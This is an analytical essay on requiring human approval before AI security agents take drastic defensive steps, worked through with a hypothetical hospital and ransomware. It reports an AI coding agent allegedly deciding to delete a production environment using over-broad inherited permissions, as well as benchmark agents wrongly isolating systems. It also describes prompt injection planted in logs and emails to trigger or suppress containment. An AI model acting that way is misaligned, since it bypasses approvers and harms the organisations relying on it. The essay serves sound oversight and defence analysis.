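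NIST has not yet standardised a threshold signature scheme. In January 2026 it issued a call for threshold schemes and related cryptography, to build a public collection of reference material (NIST, 2026). Teams first present a preview, then submit a package containing a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. An analysis phase follows.

By the last preview talks on 13 October, NIST had received 60 preview write-ups, including one for FROST. In late November it still hadn't confirmed the deadlines for full packages. Several of the proposals are threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. FROST doesn't resist such attacks, so an organisation that adopts it now should expect to replace it. NIST's notes on threshold signatures of FROST's type have been in draft since 2022.

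### The internet's root key

The best-known case of shared control over a key is in the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures leads back to one root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps in secure hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes how staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year to sign, with the root key, the working keys that will sign the root's records for the next three months.

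IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware. Each site has its own seven. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the process. Each officer keeps the physical key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card that helps unlock the hardware. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and recovering that key takes five of them.

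Only the backup arrangement uses secret sharing. The crypto officers' cards unlock a device that already contains the whole signing key, so a flaw in that device could expose the key. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes the number. The security comes from locked boxes and many witnesses. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the company Verisign prepares the file for signing a month or two before the ceremony, which external auditors attend alongside staff and the volunteers. IANA also broadcasts the ceremony online and publishes the logs.

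The officers have little to decide at the ceremony, whose purpose everyone agreed on long before. The policy restricts the root key almost entirely to signing the root's own set of keys, and no signature may be valid for longer than 21 days. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes the officers' role as helping to activate the device, watching, and attesting that the ceremony was done properly.

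In 2026 the root key changed for only the second time since 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that a key generated in 2024 took over signing on 11 October. IANA plans to revoke the old key in January 2027 and remove it in March. The logs on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) show that the device ran four separate signings at the August ceremony: one to go ahead with the change, one to extend the existing phase and two to back out. Presumably this was so the operators could postpone or reverse the change without calling the officers back. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists another four runs in November, after the switch. ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA, has also proposed changing the root key's algorithm, which has been the same since 2010.

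This planning is necessary because the officers can't gather quickly. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an emergency ceremony is expected about 48 to 72 hours after the announcement. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a single ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of the usual one. A hospital can't prepare for ransomware this way, because it doesn't know months ahead which servers it will have to disconnect.

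IANA can also bypass its own quorum. If the officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes. They must film the event and match the hashes of the file before signing it. IANA evidently considers this better than letting the signatures expire. Staff can therefore use the key without the officers, but the quorum makes it hard for them to do so unnoticed.

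### Holding a share is not approving an action

A valid threshold signature proves only that enough shares took part, not that anyone considered the action. Suppose the hospital puts its three shares on three servers, so that the key survives the failure of any one of them. The AI agent requests a signature on an order to disconnect the patient-record servers, two of the share servers respond automatically, and the equipment carries out the order, possibly before anyone at the hospital has seen it.

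Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants validate each message so that they don't become "signing oracles", devices that sign whatever anyone sends them. Each application sets its own rules for what counts as valid. Software can confirm that a request is correctly formatted and names a real server, but it can't rule out that a backup job caused the alarm behind the request unless someone has given it that information.

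The number of shares may not match the number of people. Shamir describes a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can therefore sign alone. The company may want this, but the signature is the same as one that three executives make together, so nobody could tell from the cheque whether one person or three had agreed to it.

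Splitting a key protects it against theft and loss. Approval rules govern when anyone may use the key, and they don't require it to be split. For example, members of an AWS approval team vote on a request without needing to hold key shares.

The hospital could combine the two. The analyst and one of the managers would each sign the exact disconnection order, as in the previous section, and each share server would check those approvals for itself before contributing its partial signature. An intruder who took over one share server could not disconnect anything without also taking over a second server, stealing two approvers' keys, or persuading two people to approve the wrong order.

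## How many approvers to require

The hospital requires 2 of 3 approvers to agree before disconnecting the patient-record servers. Requiring fewer approvals would let more shutdowns go ahead on false alarms, and requiring more would block or delay more of the shutdowns the hospital needs. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. The figures for the approvers are illustrative, not measurements of real people.

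### Errors in both directions

A request to disconnect the servers is *good* if a real attack is under way and *bad* if the alarm is false. Suppose each approver says yes with probability q, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the request passes if at least two approvers say yes. The chance that two particular approvers say yes and the third says no is q²(1 − q), and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of exactly two yeses is 3q²(1 − q). The chance of three yeses is q³.

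The same reasoning works for any k and n. If C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n, the chance that exactly i of them say yes is C(n,i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The request passes if i is at least k, so:

P(pass) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n,i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Suppose each of three approvers independently approves 10% of bad requests. A 1-of-3 rule then passes 27.1% of bad requests, because one mistaken approval is enough. A 2-of-3 rule passes 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 2.8%, and a 3-of-3 rule passes 0.1%.

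Requiring unanimity blocks far more good requests. If each of the three people has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, 99.3% of good requests pass under the 2-of-3 rule, compared with 85.7% under the 3-of-3 rule. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the hospital would block one needed shutdown in seven.

### How long the replies take

Suppose each approver's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes, so most replies come fairly quickly and a few take very long. This distribution is memoryless, so someone who hasn't replied after ten minutes will still take another m minutes on average.

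Three people together produce replies three times as fast as one, so the first reply takes m/3 on average. Two people then remain, and since their earlier waiting makes no difference, the next reply takes another m/2. The last takes another m. Koski, in *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables*, proves the general result, which gives the mean wait for the k-th reply:

Mean wait = m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

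With m = 6 minutes, the second of three replies arrives after 6 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 5 minutes on average, and the third after 11. If all three must approve, more than half of the average wait, 6 of the 11 minutes, is spent waiting for the last person to answer.

| Rule | Bad requests passed | Good requests passed | Mean wait for k replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 99.99% | 2 minutes |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 99.3% | 5 minutes |
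| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 85.7% | 11 minutes |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | over 99.99% | 2.7 minutes |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 99.9% | 4.7 minutes |

Adding two people to the list while keeping the threshold at two nearly halves the wait, to 2.7 minutes. But it nearly triples the share of bad requests that pass, to 8.1%, because any of ten pairs of people could now approve one by mistake. If the hospital also raises the threshold to three, the results are slightly better than 2-of-3 in every column, but every alarm wakes five people instead of three.

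These estimated waits are slightly too short because the formula counts every reply as an approval, and some are refusals. Under the 2-of-3 rule, if one of the first two people refuses a good request, the request has to wait for the third person's reply. Such refusals raise the average time to a decision from 5 minutes to about 5.6.

Approval will also take much longer than average on some nights. If approvals lapse 15 minutes after the first signature, as in the hospital's policy, a 3-of-3 request would lapse about 16% of the time even when everyone agrees, because either of the other two people could take too long. A 2-of-3 request would lapse less than 1% of the time, because both would have to take too long. Long delays are probably more common than the exponential distribution suggests, since a person whose phone is off may not reply until morning.

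### When all the approvers make the same mistake

So far the approvers have made their mistakes independently, which leaves out common-cause failures. Suppose a monitoring fault makes a backup job look exactly like ransomware, so that everyone who sees the alert approves the shutdown. If this happens with 5% of bad requests and the approvers judge the other 95% independently, the share that passes is:

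0.05 + 0.95 × P(pass)

The 2-of-3 rule now passes 7.7% of bad requests instead of 2.8%. The 3-of-3 rule passes 5.1% instead of 0.1%. Even a hundred approvers who all had to agree would pass 5%, because they would all see the same false alert.

Engineers use a similar calculation for backup equipment in nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the beta factor model in its risk-assessment handbook. In this model, components fail either separately or all together. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed version that also allows for two out of three components failing together. That version would suit the hospital better, because a misleading email about tonight's backups might fool both managers but not the analyst. According to the handbook, components can fail together because they share a design, environment, maintenance or service conditions. Approvers might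 fail together because they share the same screen, training or summary of the evidence.

Giving approvers different evidence can therefore help more than adding approvers. If the analyst inspected the file server directly and the clinical manager telephoned radiology, the common failure rate might fall from 5% to 1%. The 2-of-3 rule would then pass 3.8% of bad requests, fewer than 3-of-3 with the shared alert. It would still pass nearly all the good ones, although the phone call would take time.

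A hospital might also consider AI models as extra approvers, since they answer in seconds. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how independent such approvers would be. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers: checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority of three such votes was barely better than a single vote.

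Using different models helped, but less than one might hope. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the voters share. The correlation ρ between two voters' scores is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. For openly downloadable models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. In the simplest version of their theory, where all voters are alike, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters deciding by majority is:

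Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the chance that one voter is right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters that are right 90% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of 4.9%, so even an unlimited number of these models would only halve the 10% error rate of one. Li and Hai didn't test human approvers or security alerts, so the figure for a hospital could be quite different.

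### Choosing the threshold

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, asked how many people should have to agree before an organisation accepts a project. They compared three arrangements:

- In a *committee*, everyone evaluates the project and it goes ahead if at least k of n approve.
- In a *hierarchy*, each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved, and every level must approve. The result is the same as n-of-n.
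- In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another. The result is the same as 1-of-n.

Their test for a committee's threshold is easy to apply to the hospital. The best k is the one that maximises h₁ − βh₂, where h₁ is the share of good requests that pass and h₂ is the share of bad ones. The weight β combines how common the two kinds of request are with how much each kind of mistake costs:

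β = (share of requests that are bad × cost of approving a bad one) / (share that are good × cost of refusing a good one)

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 stops another 2.7% of bad requests but also blocks another 13.5% of good ones, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 13.5/2.7, or about 5. Moving from 1-of-3 to 2-of-3 stops another 24.3% of bad requests and blocks only another 0.7% of good ones, so it is worthwhile if β is above about 0.03. With these approvers, 2-of-3 is therefore the best choice for any β between about 0.03 and 5.

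Suppose failing to disconnect the servers in a real attack does twenty times as much harm as disconnecting them needlessly. If the agent sends ten bad requests for every good one, β is 10/20 = 0.5 and the hospital should use 2-of-3. If it sends two hundred, β is 10 and 3-of-3 is better, at least before counting the extra six minutes. How much harm that delay does depends on how fast the attack spreads. The threshold therefore depends partly on the agent's accuracy, and an agent that raises fewer false alarms needs fewer approvals.

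The common-cause failure hardly changes this choice because it lets through the same extra 5% of bad requests under every rule. Allowing for Li and Hai's more gradual correlations changed the best threshold in about 41% of their cases, after weighting. Even so, about 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting came from accounting for how frequent and serious mistakes are, and only 18% from modelling the correlations. That suggests the hospital should begin by estimating how often its alarms are false and how serious each kind of mistake is.

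Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should have a higher threshold, but that the threshold should rise by less than the number of members does. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 fits this finding, since it adds two members and raises the threshold by one. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reviews later work in this tradition, arrangements between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy can balance the two errors in ways that neither pure form can, but they require consulting more people.

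A hierarchy saves effort because an early refusal ends the process. With three levels and the hospital's figures, an average of only 1.1 people review a bad request, compared with three in a committee. But a good request that all three approve takes 18 minutes if the hospital asks them one after another, and 11 if it asks them all at once. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude that a committee loses the least from delay and a hierarchy the most. A hierarchy may suit planned deletions of old backups, but for containment the hospital should contact everyone at once.

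### Which assumptions carry over

Some of Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions fit approval software well. Their committee members send only a yes or a no, because sharing and processing everyone's information would take too much effort. An approver responding by phone at three in the morning faces similar limits. The members also want the same thing and disagree only because they have different information, which is roughly true of honest staff facing a possible attack.

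They also assume that everyone judges projects equally well. The hospital's analyst probably knows much more about backup jobs than the clinical manager, who knows more about which wards can manage on paper. Two approvals that include the analyst's may therefore be better evidence of an attack than two from the managers, but a k-of-n rule counts them equally.

A more serious difference is that nobody in their model can resubmit a rejected project to the same people. An AI agent, or an intruder who controls it, can send a new request every minute. If the approvers judged each request afresh, a 2-of-3 rule that passes 2.8% of bad requests would have about an even chance of passing at least one of 25. In practice, they might remember the earlier refusals or give in. The hospital needs a limit on repeat requests as well as an approval threshold.

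Sah and Stiglitz also point out that mistakes would disappear if evaluation were free, because the committee could be as large as needed. With the hospital's figures, the share of members voting yes would approach 95% for good projects and 10% for bad ones as the committee grew, and any threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. This requires members' errors to be independent. With a 5% common-cause failure, the hospital would still make mistakes however many approvers it added.

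Sah and Stiglitz's results can't settle whether organisations should generally be strict or permissive. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged the conditions favouring polyarchies, in which any one member can approve a project, to be more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects, where a typical bad choice loses money. Their judgement gives little reason to let any one of three people shut down a hospital's records, since a mistake there could harm patients.

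### Why unanimity can fail

The formulas treat q as fixed, but people may vote differently under a different rule. In 1998, the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict, where one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realises this may infer that the others saw strong evidence, and vote to convict despite private doubts.

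The same could happen to the hospital's clinical manager under a 3-of-3 rule. Suppose good and bad requests are equally common, and refusing a good one does as much harm as approving a bad one. The manager thinks the alarm is probably false. The manager's approval matters only if the other two approvers have said yes, and each yes is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely for a good request as for a bad one. Together they favour the shutdown by about 90 to 1. The manager's own doubt favours refusing by 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. The combined evidence favours the shutdown by 5 to 1, so the manager should approve it.

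If all three approvers reasoned this way, they would approve everything, and their approvals would carry no information. In the stable outcome, each approver who doubts a request still approves it about 14% of the time. The 3-of-3 rule then passes about 1.1% of bad requests, eleven times as many as the simple formula predicts. It is still stricter than 2-of-3 in this example, but by a much smaller margin. Under 2-of-3, an approver's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their votes then largely cancel out as evidence, so the approver does best to follow their own judgment.

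Sah and Stiglitz show conditions under which voting honestly, by following one's own evidence, is best whatever the others do, but they compare it only with voting against that evidence. Their result doesn't rule out this problem because they leave out voting yes regardless of the evidence, which is what causes the problem for unanimous juries.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory has some experimental support. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well, so the experiment doesn't establish that unanimity produces worse results. Staff woken to approve an action may not calculate like this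 at all, but each could easily assume that the other two will have checked it.

Shared failures also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* (Dewan) studies the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The rule makes sense if someone may have captured the whole court. Captured judges all vote the same way, so a single dissent shows that the whole court was not captured.

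If the hospital's approvers are fully independent, three yeses are 857 times as likely for a good request as for a bad one. If a fault makes everyone approve 5% of requests, good or bad, the ratio falls to 17. If the fault affects more than about 17.5% of requests, three yeses are weaker evidence than two yeses and a no. The hospital shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule of rejecting unanimous decisions to convict, since honest approvers will usually be unanimous when an attack is real. But it shouldn't take much reassurance from a third yes if all three people read the same summary.

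### Absence, lost keys and collusion

Under k-of-n approval, any k approvers can collude to force an action through, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing or being absent. With 2-of-3, two approvers can do either. With 3-of-3, it takes all three to force an action through but only one to block it. With 2-of-5, it takes two to force an action through and four to block it.

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not recover the result of its online election because one of three trustees had irretrievably lost their part of the decryption key. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes, according to the announcement reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*. The association decided to hold the election again with a 2-of-3 threshold, as Schneier (2025) reports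 in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The new threshold still works if one key is lost, but it allows two trustees to collude.

If each of three trustees had a 2% chance of losing their key, an election that needs all three keys would fail 5.9% of the time, and one that needs any two would fail 0.12% of the time. It also matters whether trustees understand the job, and Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that human trustees in elections rarely have a clear idea of their responsibilities.

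Shamir suggests requiring k of n key shares, with n = 2k − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. The owner can then lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, but a thief who steals k − 1 of the others can't. AWS's *Create an approval team* similarly recommends a threshold below the total number of approvers. Setting up the team, however, requires every invited approver to accept within 24 hours, and one refusal makes the team inactive.

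For the hospital, temporary absence is a bigger problem than permanent loss. Suppose each approver has only an 80% chance of being reachable in time, and those who answer judge as before. The chance that a given person approves a good request falls from 95% to 76%. The 3-of-3 rule then passes only 44% of good requests, the 2-of-3 rule 85%, the 3-of-5 rule 91% and the 2-of-5 rule 99%. Under these assumptions, reaching approvers in time matters more than their occasional misjudgment of a real attack.

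The attack can also make all five approvers unreachable at once by taking down the phone system or login service they use. Adding approvers won't help in that case. Approvers need a way to respond that doesn't depend on the hospital's own network.

Approvers' willingness to collude is also unlikely to be independent. Two people who might sabotage the hospital are more dangerous if they know and trust each other, and a manager may be able to pressure a subordinate. The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing approvers from different departments who don't report to one another. It can also set different thresholds for different actions. It could require two approvals to disconnect the servers, since a missing approver could be disastrous, and three or more to erase the backups, since a delay does little harm and two colluding employees could do permanent damage.

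## The argument from mistaken defensive actions

The hospital only needs to choose a threshold if the agent should have to ask for approval at all. The main argument for making it ask has four premises:

1. Some defensive steps do serious harm when they are mistaken.
2. An AI system will sometimes be wrong about when to take them, or an attacker will deceive it.
3. A person who is asked beforehand will stop enough of those mistakes.
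4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of delay and of wrongly refused steps.

So those steps should need human sign-off.

The conclusion covers only steps that meet all four premises. Paging the on-call analyst fails the first, because a mistaken page does little harm beyond lost sleep. A step fails the third if the approver knows nothing that the agent doesn't. Isolating a workstation that is encrypting shared files may fail the fourth, since a mistake puts one room out of action and waiting could lose the files. Even Durbin (2026), who wants human approval to be the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems, accepts in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that automated containment can be valuable in the first seconds of an attack.

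Disconnecting the patient-record servers clearly meets the first premise. Whether it meets the other three depends on numbers.

### How the premises fit together

Suppose the agent raises b false alarms for every real attack, and each needless disconnection does harm h. The approver stops a share s of the needless disconnections, but also refuses a share r of the needed ones, each of which does harm L. Waiting for an answer adds harm d per real attack on average. Sign-off is then worthwhile if:

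b × s × h > r × L + d

In the previous section's figures, s is 90%, r is 5%, and L is 20 if h is 1. With ten false alarms per real attack, the left side is 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9 and the right side is 0.05 × 20 + d = 1 + d. Sign-off is worthwhile if d is below 8, that is, if waiting lets the attack do less than about 40% of its damage.

If the agent improves until it raises only one false alarm per real attack, the left side falls to 0.9 while the right side is still at least 1, so sign-off does more harm than good even if the approver answers instantly. Half of this agent's disconnections would be needless, but on these figures the hospital should still let it act alone, because a needless disconnection does much less harm than a missed attack.

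The second premise therefore holds only if AI systems' mistakes are frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the harm done when approvers block or delay good steps.

### Two defensive changes that caused outages

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but this only protected machines that hadn't yet received it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. Hospitals cancelled appointments, television stations went off air and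 flights were disrupted, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

The update contained patterns for Falcon to compare with activity on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier patterns allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that checked new patterns was also written for 21 inputs, so it had passed the faulty one.

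Human sign-off would probably not have prevented this. CrowdStrike's engineers write these patterns, so people had already chosen the change. CrowdStrike says it released the update because an earlier stress test had gone well, it trusted the checking program, and previous patterns of this type had worked. An approver would presumably have relied on the same things.

A gradual rollout would very likely have limited the damage, because the first few computers to receive the update would have crashed soon afterwards. CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of the Falcon software in stages, but not these pattern updates. It has since added staged deployment for them and given customers more control over when they arrive.

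Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 also began with an attempt to protect customers. The company runs a network that carries traffic to websites and filters out attacks. That week, researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. In response, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall examine up to 1 megabyte of each web request, up from 128 kilobytes (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so staff turned the tool off through a separate system that sends new settings to every server within seconds.

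The second change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes from 08:47 UTC, visitors got errors from the websites of customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

Staff had followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, so an approver who checked only their compliance would have approved the change. An approver who noticed that nobody had ever used the procedure on this type of rule might have asked for a test first. Gradual rollout wouldn't have depended on anyone noticing. Cloudflare believes that the rollout changes it was already planning after an outage in November would have helped.

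Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) extends gradual rollout to all such settings, with automatic checks at each stage and automatic reversal if a check fails. Cloudflare concedes that sending changes everywhere almost instantly is useful but "rarely necessary". It also found that its own access controls had slowed repairs in both outages by keeping staff out of the tools they needed. A hospital that requires sign-off to disconnect its servers should therefore plan how staff will reconnect them quickly after a mistake.

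People, not AI systems, chose the changes that caused both outages, and CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from its AI detection. Cloudflare's November outage, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes, is a slightly closer case because it began with an automatic update to a machine-learning system that identifies bots. But nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that an AI system judged the update necessary.

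The two cases show that defensive changes can do serious harm, but they are better evidence for gradual rollout than for sign-off. Both changes did something nobody intended, whereas disconnecting the hospital's record servers would do what the agent intended, but possibly in response to a false alarm. If the agent disconnected one server first as a trial, the hospital would learn that some wards had lost their records, which it could have predicted, but not whether the attack was real. A person or another system has to check the alarm itself, so a well-informed approver would be more useful at the hospital than at CrowdStrike.

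### How often AI agents get it wrong

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is the most direct test of the second premise. It simulates an incident in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to take it. Meanwhile, an AI agent has up to 15 steps to investigate and respond, and can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each.

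| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also contained other things by mistake, taking a little over four wrong actions for every ten right ones. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had retrieved trustworthy evidence about the target.

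The greater restraint that Barnes credits to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflects that it acted less often. Among the incidents in which it contained something, it made at least one wrong containment in 72% (45 divided by 62.5), compared with 70% to 82.5% for the other three models.

These numbers are high, but the hospital can't use them as its value of b. Every incident in the test contained a real attack, so the results show how often an agent acts against the wrong target during an attack, not how often it mistakes a backup job for an attack. The models tested were current at the start of 2026, and later ones may do better. Barnes did not have human analysts work through the same incidents.

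AI systems also make the opposite mistake of dismissing real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network, based on Google's published descriptions of its own, and had language models review security alerts. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks.

Results improved when fixed rules decided in advance which alerts the model could dismiss. Under those rules, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new networks. Canale describes the simulation as a best case because it logs every part of the network, which real organisations rarely do.

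*SecRespond* (2026) tested how well 23 leading models respond after a break-in. The models received copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud machines, along with the alerts from a security product, and had to find everything wrong and plan the repair. They reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but often missed intrusions that had raised no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines.

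Sign-off does little to prevent missed attacks. An approver sees only the steps that the agent proposes, so if the agent dismisses the alert from radiology, nobody receives a request. If the agent proposes isolating the workstation but has overlooked a second compromised machine, the approver has to notice a machine that the request doesn't mention. The four-premise argument concerns harmful actions, so a hospital that adopted sign-off because of it would still need another safeguard against harmful inaction.

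### Amazon's Kiro agent

The most disputed case outside the laboratory involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

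Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said that the disruption was very limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. Amazon's statement doesn't cover whether Kiro chose to delete anything.

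The two accounts are largely compatible. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an excerpt from another news report, adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people and was using its operator's permissions. A human mistake gave the agent its access, but if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent made the decision to delete.

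The hospital already had an approval rule, and the agent got around it without having to deceive anyone. An agent that inherits an administrator's permissions can do whatever the administrator can, unless the system that carries out the command checks for the approvals itself.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Its statement doesn't limit this rule to AI tools. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related outage at AWS entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

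A separate dispute followed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement, though it confirms the peer-review rule that followed the Kiro outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

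According to Amazon, only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The mistake got through even though a person, not the AI, decided whether to act on the advice. This is a single incident, and the engineer was asking for help rather than reviewing a proposal, so it is weak evidence of how well approvers perform in general.

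These incidents support the second premise only by analogy, because none of them was a defensive step. They are evidence that an agent with broad access may choose a drastic solution to an ordinary problem.

### Provoking a defender into harming itself

If the agent disconnects the servers whenever it sees signs of ransomware, an attacker could take the hospital's records offline by faking those signs, without encrypting the records. From the workstation in radiology, the attacker could rewrite several thousand worthless files and use a stolen password to log in to one of the record servers. The agent would detect what looked like ransomware reaching the servers and disconnect them. The wards would switch to paper, and the attacker could repeat the attack after the servers came back.

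Simple automation has long had this weakness. If a login system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a doctor's username can lock the doctor out by entering five wrong ones.

AI agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that the agent will read and may obey. A defensive agent can't avoid such text, because investigating an attack means reading the attacker's emails and the log entries the attacker created. Barnes planted text of this kind in every simulated incident. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model, while text written to fit the situation succeeded in 15% to 25%. Barnes counted an injection as successful if the agent used a tool on something that had appeared only in the planted text, such as a machine's name, so some of the successes may have been harmless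 searches and not wrongful containment.

Planted text can also keep an agent from responding to an attack. In Canale's simulation, attackers wrote innocent explanations into the parts of the logs they controlled, and the language model then dismissed even more of the attacks. An attacker could use one message to make the agent ignore a real intrusion and another to make it disconnect a healthy server.

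Requiring sign-off means the attacker has to fool a person too. The clinical manager can phone radiology, and the radiographer's answer won't depend on the logs. But if the manager reads only the agent's summary, the same planted text may fool both of them. The phone call may not be conclusive either, because in this example somebody really has broken into the workstation. The manager has to judge whether the record servers are in danger, which is harder than judging whether anything is wrong.

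### The NCSC's case for caution

Dave Chismon's September 2026 article for the NCSC explains why mistakes of this kind may be hard to train out of an AI system. It begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker learns that a piece of malware works when it makes contact from inside the victim's network. Martin reports that Chismon thinks that automated tools handle such clear signals of success well and that defenders often lack them.

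Suppose the hospital's agent disconnects the servers and nobody encrypts the records. The records survive whether the agent stopped an attack or there was no attack to stop. An agent trained only on whether the records survived would learn that disconnecting the servers always works. To correct this, someone has to investigate each alarm afterwards and measure any harm the disconnection caused on the wards.

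Defenders also have to keep an organisation running while they protect it. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) lists some obstacles from the NCSC article: finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Attackers don't have to keep the victim's organisation running. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which one person with little infrastructure can deploy automated attacks, while automated defence takes extensive integration, testing and coordination.

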